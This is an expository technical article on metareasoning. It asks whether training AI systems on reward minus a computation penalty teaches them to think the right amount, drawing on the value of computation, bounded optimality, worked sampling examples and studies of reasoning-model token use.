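# Does training on reward minus computation cost produce optimal decisions about when to think?

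## Thinking as a choice that can be learned from reward

Some AI systems learn from experience how much to compute before they act or answer. A chess program must decide how many positions to examine before it moves, and a language model must decide how long to reason before it answers. Engineers can fix these amounts with a time or length limit. They can also train the system to set them case by case, by scoring each attempt on its result minus a penalty for the computation it used. Reward-trained compute allocation means using a rule learned from such scores to decide how much to compute and on what. Whether a system trained this way thinks the right amount is an open question.

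Two older ideas give "the right amount" of thinking an exact meaning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed the value of computation, which measures the benefit of a further step of thinking minus its computation cost. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defines bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run. An essay published by Edge describes bounded optimality as "thinking just the right amount before acting" and gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, where a decision to pull the pedestrian clear is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

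### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent could take in a given situation. In modern systems, the rule is a neural network, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning is any method that adjusts the policy to increase its expected reward.

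Policy-gradient training does this by trial. The agent samples its choices from the policy's probabilities and collects a total reward R. The training algorithm compares R with a baseline b, often the average reward of other attempts, and then moves the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(choices made)

Here π(choices made) is the probability the policy gave to the choices the agent made, and ∇ marks the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The update makes those choices more likely if the attempt beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short. Averaged over many attempts, these updates move the weights in a direction that increases expected reward.

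The algorithm is convenient because it can learn without an explanation of why an attempt went well. But it credits every choice in a successful attempt, including the useless ones, so learning which choices helped takes many attempts.

### Putting a price on thinking

A computation, or thinking step, is an internal step that changes what the agent will do but doesn't change the world, such as running a simulation or writing a line of reasoning. When the agent can choose between thinking more and acting now, its policy can assign a probability to thinking as it would to any other choice. However, an agent rewarded only for results has no reason to stop while more thinking might still help. The designer therefore sets a computation cost, written c, and subtracts it from the reward for each computation. The net reward is the reward of the final decision minus the total cost of the computations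 that led to it. The metalevel decision problem is the whole sequence of choices between performing another computation and stopping to act.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday example. An agent must predict whether a stock price will go up or down, earning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Before answering, it may deliberate repeatedly, up to a limit. Each round reduces its reward by c and yields one piece of evidence for "up" or "down". The evidence is unreliable, since each piece points up with the same unknown probability that the price will rise.

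Suppose the agent initially treats every value of that unknown probability as equally likely. If it guesses immediately, it is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0. One piece of evidence makes it two-thirds sure, which raises the expected reward to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A first thought is therefore worthwhile if it subtracts less than 1/3 from the reward.

Now consider another. With probability 2/3 the new evidence agrees with the old, the agent becomes three-quarters sure, and it expects 1/2. With probability 1/3 the evidence conflicts, and the agent is back to even odds and an expected reward of 0. The average of these is 1/3, exactly what the agent had already, so another thought followed by an immediate answer buys nothing. But a conflict leaves the agent in a position where one further thought would lift its expected reward from 0 to 1/5. An agent that thinks twice, and a third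 time only to break a tie, therefore expects 2/5 before costs and uses two and a third thoughts on average. Which habit is better depends on the price:

| Habit | Net reward at c = 0.02 | at c = 0.1 | at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Think once | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Think twice, then break any tie | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.53 |

A reward-trained agent doesn't do this arithmetic. It begins by thinking and stopping more or less at random. At a computation cost of 0.02, the attempts in which it broke ties earn slightly more on average than those in which it stopped after one thought, so policy-gradient training gradually makes tie-breaking more likely. It takes thousands of predictions to distinguish the difference from luck, because the average gap is only 0.04 while a single prediction earns either +1 or −1. Callaway and colleagues reduced that noise by training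 their agent on the expected reward given its current evidence instead of the reward it received. The two have the same average as long as the agent's model of the problem is unbiased.

### Halting networks, simulating agents and reasoning models

The earliest neural networks to learn how long to think did so without reinforcement learning in the strict sense. In 2016 Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time for recurrent networks, which process their input by applying the same layer repeatedly. After each pass the network produces a halting score. When the scores add up to nearly one, it stops and blends the results of its passes into an answer. Graves added a "ponder cost" to the training error to discourage passes that did not reduce the error enough. PonderNet, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell published in 2021, replaced the running total with a probability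 of halting at each step. Training minimised the expected error over all possible stopping points, plus a penalty for departing from a preset distribution of stopping times. This penalty worked more like a preference for a certain number of steps than a fixed penalty on each step. These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but their training objective, error plus a penalty for time, has the same form as net reward with the sign reversed.

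Other work studies agents that simulate before they act. In 2017 Jessica Hamrick and colleagues trained a controller to steer a spacecraft to a target through the pull of several planets. Before firing the engine, the controller could test a manoeuvre in an internal model, with a penalty for each test. It learned from reward how many tests to run and which model to use. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate ahead of a tornado. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a stricken city. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Simulations carry no separate penalty, but the deadline limits how many the manager can run. The learned policy picks the next city to simulate within a few milliseconds, a negligible time compared with the simulation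 itself. Much of the advantage is lost when choosing what to think about takes nearly as long as thinking.

Most current interest is in language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes a chain of tokens for its own use before it answers. Each reasoning token fits the definition of a computation, because it affects the model's answer but nothing outside the model. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses this correspondence to define a training score. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. A chain's score rose with how much it increased the log-probability of the correct answer, and fell in proportion to its length. The researchers trained the model to imitate the chains that scored above the average for their question, and repeated the cycle five times.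 This procedure, known as expert iteration, is similar to policy-gradient training in that it reinforces chains that score above average, but it discards the failures, whereas a policy gradient would make them less likely.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that selects reasoning chains for correctness alone. On questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 171 tokens, against 223 under STaR, and one with 8 billion averaged 146, against 215. Accuracy was slightly higher in both cases, but the margins of error overlap, so the safe reading is that the models used about a quarter to a third fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

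A model could save that much by reasoning less about everything. To check, the researchers separated easy questions, which the untrained model could answer without reasoning, from hard ones, which it could not. The trained models wrote less on the easy questions, by as much as half for the smaller model, so they were allocating reasoning according to difficulty. The difference was larger than with STaR. However, the models were small and the questions mostly modest in difficulty. The large reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025 learned to write long chains of reasoning by being rewarded for results, and these are the models for which the price of a token matters commercially.

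### Where the idea came from

The idea of subtracting the cost of computation is older than these systems. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1952 Good distinguished type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of inference cost, from type II rationality, which takes that cost into account. In 1968 he applied the idea to game-playing programs. The economist Herbert Simon described the goal similarly, as the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian).

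In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon granted that one can introduce a cost of computation and a marginal return from it, then calculate the best point at which to stop. But he regarded this as a formal way of looking at the matter and still called such methods "satisficing", a term for settling on an acceptable choice instead of the best one. In his view, the main task was to devise a procedure that somebody could carry out. The same reservation applies to trained networks, because writing down the net reward is easy but does not provide such a procedure.

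Horvitz and colleagues devised procedures for deciding when a medical program should keep computing. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. More computing would sharpen its estimate of the chance of respiratory failure. But if her lungs are failing, treatment loses value with every moment of delay, and if they are not, an unnecessary ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and the risk of pneumonia. The program weighs the expected improvement in the decision against the loss from delay. This requires knowledge of how its calculations tend to progress, which Horvitz and colleagues noted a system could acquire through experience.

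In the same year, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reported an Othello program that soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of looking ahead in such board games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to judge a position, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

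However, calculating the value of every possible computation is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Wefald avoided this by learning an approximation to the value of computation, so that the program could use an estimate instead of calculating the value. *Adaptive Learning of Decision-Theoretic Search Control Knowledge* (Wefald and Russell, 1989) dealt directly with this learning. Russell and Subramanian later predicted that learning would be important in discovering bounded-optimal designs, and that research would come to focus on whether the learning converges to the optimum.

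More than two decades after the original proposal, Callaway and colleagues could list only preliminary steps, and they called learning to approximate bounded-optimal information processing "an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence". To their knowledge, nobody in AI had yet tried model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from reward without a built-in model of what each choice leads to, on the metalevel decision problem. Hamrick's spacecraft controller is arguably an exception. Callaway and colleagues' own method fitted just a few weights, and they named policy gradients among the alternatives others might try.

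### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that a system can learn when to think has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that training on net reward improves how the system allocates computation, so that it ends up with more net reward than it began with, partly because it stops computing where that helps little. The strong version is that training converges on the optimum, so that the final policy thinks exactly when the value of computation is positive, or is the bounded-optimal program for its machine.

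In the stock example with a computation penalty of 0.02, an agent that has learned to think once before answering, instead of guessing, already satisfies the weak claim. The strong claim also requires it to learn to keep thinking when the evidence is tied, and even when three pieces are split two to one, because continuing increases expected reward after the penalty. De Sabbata and colleagues' results support the weak claim for language models, but they cannot settle the strong one because nobody has calculated how many tokens an ideal policy for those models would write.

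Three objections apply to inferring the strong claim from the weak one. First, a network may be unable to represent the best rule for stopping, or gradient training may fail to find it. Second, training optimises for whatever computation penalty the designer sets, so a penalty that misstates the real cost of time and hardware produces a policy fitted to the wrong problem. Third, if stopping early never increases net reward on the training problems, the system has no opportunity to learn when to do so.

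## The value of one more computation

Judging the strong claim requires knowing the value of one more computation. That value depends on the results the agent already has and on what the agent would do after seeing the new result.

### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, describe an agent that must pick one of several options. Each option has a utility, a number that measures how good it would be to take it. The agent doesn't know these numbers, but it has probabilities for them. It can also perform computations, each of which returns a result that bears on the utilities, as a simulated game bears on the quality of a chess move. The metalevel decision problem then has four parts:

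- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have returned so far. The list starts empty.
- In every state, the agent can perform another computation or stop.
- A computation adds its result to the list and costs c, the price of computation.
- On stopping, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility given the list, and its reward is that expected utility.

Hay and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the same amount from the reward for every computation is a simplification. A deadline fits into the same scheme if the state also records the time used.

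A metalevel policy specifies what to do in each state: which computation to perform, or to stop. The value of a policy π starting from state s is its expected net reward, and Hay and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives its form:

V^π(s) = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N) − c·N ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, N is the number of computations the policy performs before it stops, S_N is the state in which it stops, and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i in that state. The value of a policy is therefore the expected quality of its final choice minus c times the expected number of computations. This follows by addition, because each of the N computations subtracts c from the total and the final choice adds one reward. Only these two averages affect the policy's value, so an agent that spends a hundred computations on one decision in ten and none on the rest does as well as an agent that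 spends ten on every decision, if their final choices are equally good on average.

### Continuing minus stopping

The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the final choice from performing a given computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. Callaway and colleagues take this definition from Russell and Wefald. Stopping has a VOC of zero, so the best policy is to perform the computation with the highest VOC and stop when none is positive.

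The argument about trained agents depends on another way of writing the same quantity. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected net reward of doing a in state s and following the best policy from then on. If the agent stops, it gets the best expected utility currently on offer, so Q*(s, stop) = maxᵢ μᵢ(s). If it performs a computation, Theorem 4 gives the expected quality of its eventual choice minus c times the expected number of computations, including the one it is about to do. Subtracting one from the other gives

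VOC = (E[maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N)] − maxᵢ μᵢ(s)) − c·E[N] = Q*(s, continue) − Q*(s, stop)

The middle expression is the definition, improvement minus computation cost, and the right-hand expression is the value of continuing minus the value of stopping.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues state the same identity in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* for agents that plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover working out a route as a sandstorm approaches. Their Q-values measure costs, so they subtract in the opposite order. Thinking uses the rover's battery power and exposes it to the storm, at a rate that varies with its situation. The identity still holds because it requires only that benefits and costs share one scale.

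Calculating the VOC means working out what the agent would do after every possible result, then after every result that might follow, and so on. The myopic value of computation avoids this by treating the next computation as the last:

myopic VOC = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(S₁)] − maxᵢ μᵢ(s) − c

where S₁ is the state after one more result. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption. According to the summary of their 1991 book by Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, their general formula did allow for computations that lead only to further computations, and averaged over everything the agent might do next. The single-step assumption replaced that average with an immediate decision. The 1989 paper by Russell and Wefald had already shown that the assumption is untenable in general, though they built their game-playing program on it.

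### The same difference in policy-gradient training

An agent trained by policy gradients never calculates a VOC, but its updates contain a closely related difference. Consider a state s in which the agent currently continues with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p. Suppose a single adjustable number z controls this choice by setting the odds, so that p/(1 − p) = e^z. The update rule multiplies (R − b), the net reward minus the baseline, by the gradient of the log-probability of the choice made. That gradient works out as 1 − p if the agent continued and −p if it stopped. Weighting each case by how often it occurs, the average update to z is

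p(1 − p)(Q^π(s, continue) − b) − (1 − p)p(Q^π(s, stop) − b) = p(1 − p) × [Q^π(s, continue) − Q^π(s, stop)]

The baseline cancels, and so does the penalty for earlier computations, which is the same whether the agent now continues or stops. This leaves the value of continuing minus the value of stopping. Training makes continuing more likely when this difference is positive and less likely when it is negative. The factor p(1 − p) affects only the speed of this change. It is largest at p = 0.5, when the agent is undecided, and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01.

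This differs from the VOC only in using Q^π instead of Q*. Q* is the value of a choice if the agent acts optimally afterwards, while Q^π is its value if the agent continues with its current policy, including any mistakes that policy still makes at this stage of training. The two are equal if the agent already acts optimally in every state it could reach from here.

Researchers have trained metalevel policies in this way. Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, applied reinforcement learning to the search in a program that plays the board game Hex. Langlois, in *Metalevel RL for MCTS*, identifies the method as a policy-gradient algorithm that estimates "advantages". The advantage of a choice is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the policy's choices in that state, so the advantage of continuing minus the advantage of stopping equals the difference between their Q-values. De Sabbata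 and colleagues' score for reasoning chains measures this difference for a whole chain at once. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, present that score as an application of the VOC. The average score, too, describes the model's current way of reasoning and not the best one.

### A worked example

Hay and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent chooses between two options, each of which yields a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, and each simulation succeeds at the option's true rate. Suppose each simulation, or sample, subtracts 0.005 from the agent's utility.

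A success is twice as likely under the high rate as under the low one, so each success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3 and each failure halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, meaning successes minus failures. At a lead of 1, the probability of the high rate is 2/3, and the second option's expected utility is 5/9, or about 0.556. At a lead of 2, the probability is 4/5 and the expected utility is 0.6. At leads of −1 and −2, the expected utility falls to 4/9 and 0.4, so the agent would take the first option, which gives 0.5.

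If the agent stops at once, its expected reward is 0.5. If it takes one sample and then chooses, half the time it sees a success and takes the second option, with an expected reward of 0.556, and half the time it sees a failure and takes the first option, with an expected reward of 0.5. The average is 0.528, or 0.523 after subtracting the computation cost. The myopic VOC is therefore about 0.023, so an agent following the myopic rule takes the sample.

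Now suppose that the sample was a success. A second sample would succeed with probability 5/9, raising the second option's expected utility to 0.6. It would fail with probability 4/9, leaving the two options level at 0.5. The average is

5/9 × 0.6 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9

which is what the agent expected before. The sample is worthless on its own because neither result would give the agent a reason to switch. After another success it would keep the second option, and after a failure it could keep it without loss. If the first sample was a failure, the best possible news is again a tie, and the agent could stay with the first option. So the myopic value of a second sample is zero before cost and −0.005 after it, and the myopic rule stops after one.

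Treating a tie as worth only 0.5 is a mistake because a tie returns the agent to its starting state, where a sample was worth more than its computation cost. The best rule at this cost is to keep sampling until successes and failures differ by two. Half the time the agent ends with two more successes than failures and expects 0.6. The other half, it ends with two more failures than successes and takes the first option for 0.5, so the average quality of its choice is 0.55.

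The samples can be counted in pairs. Whichever rate is true, a pair contains one success and one failure with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which leaves the agent tied again. (Hay and colleagues give this probability as 1/3, which appears to be a slip.) With probability 5/9, the two results match and the agent stops sampling. It needs 9/5 pairs on average, or 3.6 samples, which cost 0.018, so its net reward is 0.55 − 0.018 = 0.532. Waiting for a difference of three would raise the quality of the choice to 0.565 but take seven samples on average, for a net reward of 0.530.

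| Lead | Value of stopping | Myopic VOC | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | +0.023 | +0.032 |
| 1 | 0.556 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
| −1 | 0.500 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
| 2 | 0.600 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| −2 | 0.500 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

Thinking can add at most 0.032 to this agent's net reward, and the myopic rule obtains about 70% of that. The best rule depends on the cost per sample. Above about 0.0085, it is best to take a single sample, and below about 0.0044, it is better to wait for a difference of three or more.

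In the same example, the training signal can have the opposite sign from the VOC. Suppose an agent in training tracks both its lead and how many samples it has taken, and has seen one success. If it currently stops whenever two samples end in a tie, a second sample gains nothing and costs 0.005, so training discourages it, even though its VOC is +0.009. If the agent always takes a third sample at such a tie and then stops, the tie is worth 0.523, and taking the second sample is better than stopping by 0.005. The training signal for the second sample changes sign when the agent takes a third at about half of these ties. Training also rewards the third sample, by about 0.023 each time, so the agent can learn the better policy. But it can try a third sample only after taking a second, and training may meanwhile be making second samples rarer.

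### How long the best policy thinks

The myopic rule in the example stops too early, but Hay and colleagues' Theorem 7 shows that it never continues when the best policy would stop. The myopic rule performs a computation only if computing once and then stopping beats stopping immediately. That plan is also available to the best policy, so the best policy must continue too. The theorem covers only whether to continue, and the best policy may perform a different computation.

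Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic rule is optimal when computation has diminishing returns, meaning that each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The worked example breaks this condition, because three samples in a row improve the expected quality of the choice by 0.028, then 0, then 0.012. Callaway and colleagues expect the same in their tornado problem, where one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people in place, but two or more could. In tests with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that lowering the computation cost soon stopped helping the myopic rule, because it quickly reached a state in which no single result could change its choice. A "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time, did much better.

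The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the truth before choosing. Theorem 5 uses it to set a limit in the other direction, stating that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by c. This follows from Theorem 4. The best policy can't do worse than stopping at once, so c times its expected number of computations can't exceed the expected improvement in its choice, and that improvement can't exceed the value of perfect information. In the worked example, an agent that knew the second option's true rate would expect 2/3 half the time and 1/2 the other half, or 0.583 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.083, so with c = 0.005 the best policy can average at most 16.7 samples. It actually averages 3.6, so the limit is loose.

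The limit applies to the average, and individual decisions can exceed it. After every tie the agent faces the same problem as at the start, however many samples it has taken, so it should sample again. About one decision in 650 is still tied after 16 samples. The agent then takes a seventeenth, which brings its total computation cost to 0.085, more than perfect information was worth at the start. Hay and colleagues use the example to refute the intuitive idea that an optimal agent's computation cost never exceeds what the decision is worth. The best policy still stops with probability one, because any policy with an infinite expected number of computations has a value of minus infinity.

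Other problems do have a fixed maximum number of samples. If the second option's rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the best policy takes at most 1/(4c) − 3 samples, or 47 when the cost per sample, c, is 0.005. To prove this, Hay and colleagues first show that if the myopic rule stops in a state and in every state the agent could reach from it, the best policy stops there too. As results accumulate, each new one moves the estimate less, until the expected benefit of one more sample is less than c in every later state. This maximum also makes the best policy practical to calculate, in time that grows with the square of 1/c.

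These results affect how to interpret the length of a reasoning model's output. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems by people and by six reasoning models. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models used more tokens in their failed attempts. On relational reasoning problems, the models' successful attempts were also longer when Wang analysed the models separately, though a joint analysis again found a difference from people. Each model attempted each problem once, so the comparison is between different models on the same problem. Wang's interpretation is that people may give up when further work looks unlikely to bring progress, while the models keep going.

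A long failure doesn't prove that the agent should have stopped sooner, although that reading is plausible. In the worked example, an agent following the best policy picks the right option 80% of the time whether it takes two samples or twenty, because it always stops at the same level of confidence. If problems vary in difficulty and the agent learns how hard each one is only by working on it, working for a long time without becoming confident suggests that further work will achieve little. The best policy may then be to stop at lower confidence, in which case longer attempts will fail more often. Showing that a model thinks too long would require knowing the expected value of continuing at the moment it continued, which the outcome of one attempt doesn't reveal.

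### Which computation to perform

When several computations are available, the agent must also decide which one to perform. A convenient method would be to score each computation based only on the option it concerns and always perform the one with the highest score, which statisticians call an index rule. John Gittins showed in 1979 that an index rule is optimal for a family of bandit problems in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and values earlier winnings more than later ones.

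Hay and colleagues prove that metalevel decision problems have no such rule in general. In their counterexample, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. The agent can examine option 1 or option 2 to learn its exact value, and each examination subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. If option 3 is worth 0, the expected gain over stopping is 0.05 for examining option 1 first and about 0.01 for examining option 2 first. If option 3 is worth 1, examining option 2 first becomes the better choice, with a gain of 0.2 compared with about 0.14 for option 1.

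Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases. But when option 3 is worth 1, checking option 2 can protect the agent from a poor choice, because the agent can take option 3 if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. When option 3 is worth 0, it offers no such protection. A metalevel policy, learned or designed, therefore has to take all the options into account when it evaluates a computation about one of them. The value of a known alternative also affects whether to think at all. Hay and colleagues show that, for a given state, computing is worthwhile only if the alternative's value falls within a certain range. If that value is far above or far below the other options, no result is likely to improve the choice enough to outweigh the computation cost.

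*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) applies this kind of model to people choosing between snacks. It treats each look at a snack as a computation that gives a noisy estimate of how much the person would like it. The model subtracts from the reward for each look, and subtracts more when the gaze shifts to another snack. The near-optimal policy directs the most looks to snacks whose value is uncertain and close to that of the other snacks. With three snacks, it rarely directs a look to one that seems well below the best, because more information about it probably wouldn't change the choice. When fitted to half of the recorded choices, the model reproduced many features of people's gaze in the other half.

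Standard bandit methods are a poor fit for metalevel problems for another reason. A gambler who tries a bad slot machine loses real money, so bandit methods steer away from options that look poor, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for a gambler who keeps playing. Even so, the popular search method UCT uses a bandit rule to choose which moves to simulate. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program that used UCT, so that it chose its simulations for the first move by their estimated value and saved unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original. Hay and colleagues chose its stopping threshold by testing which value won the most games.

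### Estimating the value in a real program

Russell and Wefald's Othello program, MGSS*, was the first test of these ideas in a complete game. It repeated two steps. As long as some computation had a positive expected net value, it performed the one with the highest. When none did, it played the move that looked best. Each computation expanded a position, which means generating and evaluating the positions that could follow it. Suppose the current best move has an estimated value of α, and a computation could change the estimate for a rival move. Its expected benefit before cost is then

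∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α

where p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new estimate. A new estimate below α contributes nothing, since the program would play the same move as before. This also allowed the program to skip any position that could not affect the choice of move, however interesting it might be in itself. The formula is the myopic value of computation, since it assumes that the program will move as soon as it has the new estimate.

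MGSS* had to generate all the positions that could follow a given position at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written around 1990 and put online later, describes a successor, MGSS2, that could generate them one at a time and stop partway. Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta search, with both programs using the same evaluation function. When alpha-beta looked two moves ahead, each program won eight games, and MGSS2 examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. When alpha-beta looked six moves ahead, MGSS2 won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4.6 million, about one sixtieth as many.

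Eight games are too few to measure playing strength, but a sixtyfold difference in the number of positions examined is hard to attribute to luck. The comparison doesn't include the time MGSS2 spent estimating which positions to examine. Russell also adjusted the penalty for time until the program played at least as well as alpha-beta, so the experiment shows that some penalty works well, but not that the program used the correct one.

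The myopic form is still in use. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from an agent's possible actions. The model can refine each prediction up to four times, and the paper defines the value of another refinement as the expected gain in task utility minus a fixed penalty. Training, however, replaces that gain with the reduction in prediction error from each refinement. This substitute can mislead because a more accurate prediction doesn't help the planner if it would choose the same action anyway. The Othello formula was designed to avoid this problem.

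Full VOC is much harder to obtain. Lin and colleagues prove that deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, so the extra work grows at a moderate rate with the size of the problem. They still consider it impractical. Their proof runs the planner to completion and records every step, and by then the agent has solved the problem it was deciding whether to think about. The agent would also have to decide how long to spend deciding when to plan, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Finally, their result assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of its planning will turn out. Without that knowledge, they observe, it faces a reinforcement learning problem, which they regard as unworkable in the middle of a task. Training in advance moves this learning out of the task and spreads the computation it requires over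 all the later decisions that use the trained policy.

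## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

The VOC leaves out the time it takes to decide whether to think. In a chess program, the code that decides whether to examine another position runs on the same processor as the code that examines it, and uses time on the same game clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed judging the whole program by the results it gets on its machine, so that the time spent deciding whether to think also counts.

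### Four standards and a chess clock

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality. Tournament chess, in which a player who runs out of time loses, shows how they differ.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed, and takes it without delay. In chess, it would play the move with the best expected score against its opponents, taking the clock into account. No machine can do this, because working out the move takes time.

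A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started deliberating. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, but it may take 10^50 times longer than the game clock allows. In Russell and Subramanian's view, AI research had mostly aimed at this standard and then relied on shortcuts to make its programs usable.

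Metalevel rationality means choosing the best sequence of computations for each decision. A metalevel-rational chess program would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it can find within the time limit. An agent that exactly maximised the value of computation (VOC) would meet this standard only if the maximising itself required no computation.

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the best expected results among all the programs its machine can run. For example, among the chess programs that a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can run, at least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. That program may estimate the VOC, search to a fixed depth or use a method nobody has thought of, and it will sometimes play a poor move because finding a better one would take too long.

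### What the definition contains

Russell and Subramanian's Definition 6 puts this in one line:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l in L_M

At each time step, the machine M takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. The action can be null, meaning that the agent is still computing and does nothing yet. The definition therefore accounts for delay, because the world keeps changing while the program produces null actions.

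L_M, the set of programs that M can run, is finite because M's memory is finite. For example, eight megabytes hold 2^26 bits, which allows 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. A finite set of scores always has a highest one, so a bounded-optimal program always exists, though several programs may tie. The definition of perfect rationality has the same form but maximises over every possible mapping from observations to actions, including mappings that no program on M could carry out in time, so M may have no perfectly rational program.

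**E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. An environment specifies how the world responds to each action and what the agent observes. V is the program's expected utility:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(history of the world when l runs on M in E)

U assigns a number to the whole history of the world according to what the designer wants. The program need not represent U.

The formula has no separate term for computation cost. Thinking lowers a program's score only through its effects on the world, such as a lost game or a late answer. Net reward includes a computation penalty c set by the designer, so the two measures rank programs the same way only if c reflects the actual loss from computing.

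### Why the regress stops

Counting the cost of deliberation within each decision leads to the regress that Lin and colleagues noted. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes it in the notation of the economist John Conlisk. An agent facing a problem P should instead solve F(P), which includes the cost of deliberation. But solving F(P) also requires deliberation, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on. Most researchers stop at F(P) and assume that it is good enough.

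In the earlier example with two options, each sample reduced the agent's reward by 0.005, and the best sampling rule raised its net reward from 0.5 to 0.532. If the agent recalculates this rule before every decision, and the calculation takes as long as seven samples, it loses another 0.035 and ends up with 0.497, which is less than it would get by guessing. Checking first whether the calculation is worthwhile helps only if the check takes little computation. So an agent that maximises the VOC exactly for each decision must either ignore the computation this takes or add another level of reasoning to account for it.

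A program that stores the rule "stop at a lead of two" skips the calculation and keeps nearly all of the 0.532. The agent cannot establish that this rule is good enough within a single decision without doing the calculation the rule is meant to avoid. The justification comes from comparing programs over all the decisions they will make.

Definition 6 makes this comparison. Each candidate is a complete program, and all its reasoning about reasoning runs on M and takes time that affects its score, however many levels it has. The regress ends because all of the agent's deciding happens inside the program. Work on computation-limited agents still uses this kind of accounting. For example, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts selecting computations as part of an agent's work, along with reading observations and updating beliefs. Russell and Subramanian add that metalevel rationality and bounded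 optimality coincide if the designer is preparing the agent for a single decision in a single situation.

Das says bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality to the designer but does not remove it, because the designer still has to find the best program. He considers it more reasonable to solve this problem once than to demand that the agent be rational at every decision. For example, a million seconds of design work spread over a billion decisions adds only a thousandth of a second to each.

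*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a problem in which an agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and an alternative that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A designer who ranks programs avoids this contradiction, because a program that takes the sure payment gets 1/2 and one that takes the alternative gets 0. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the designer may face the same kind of paradox, for instance if the payments depend on a prediction of which program the designer will choose.

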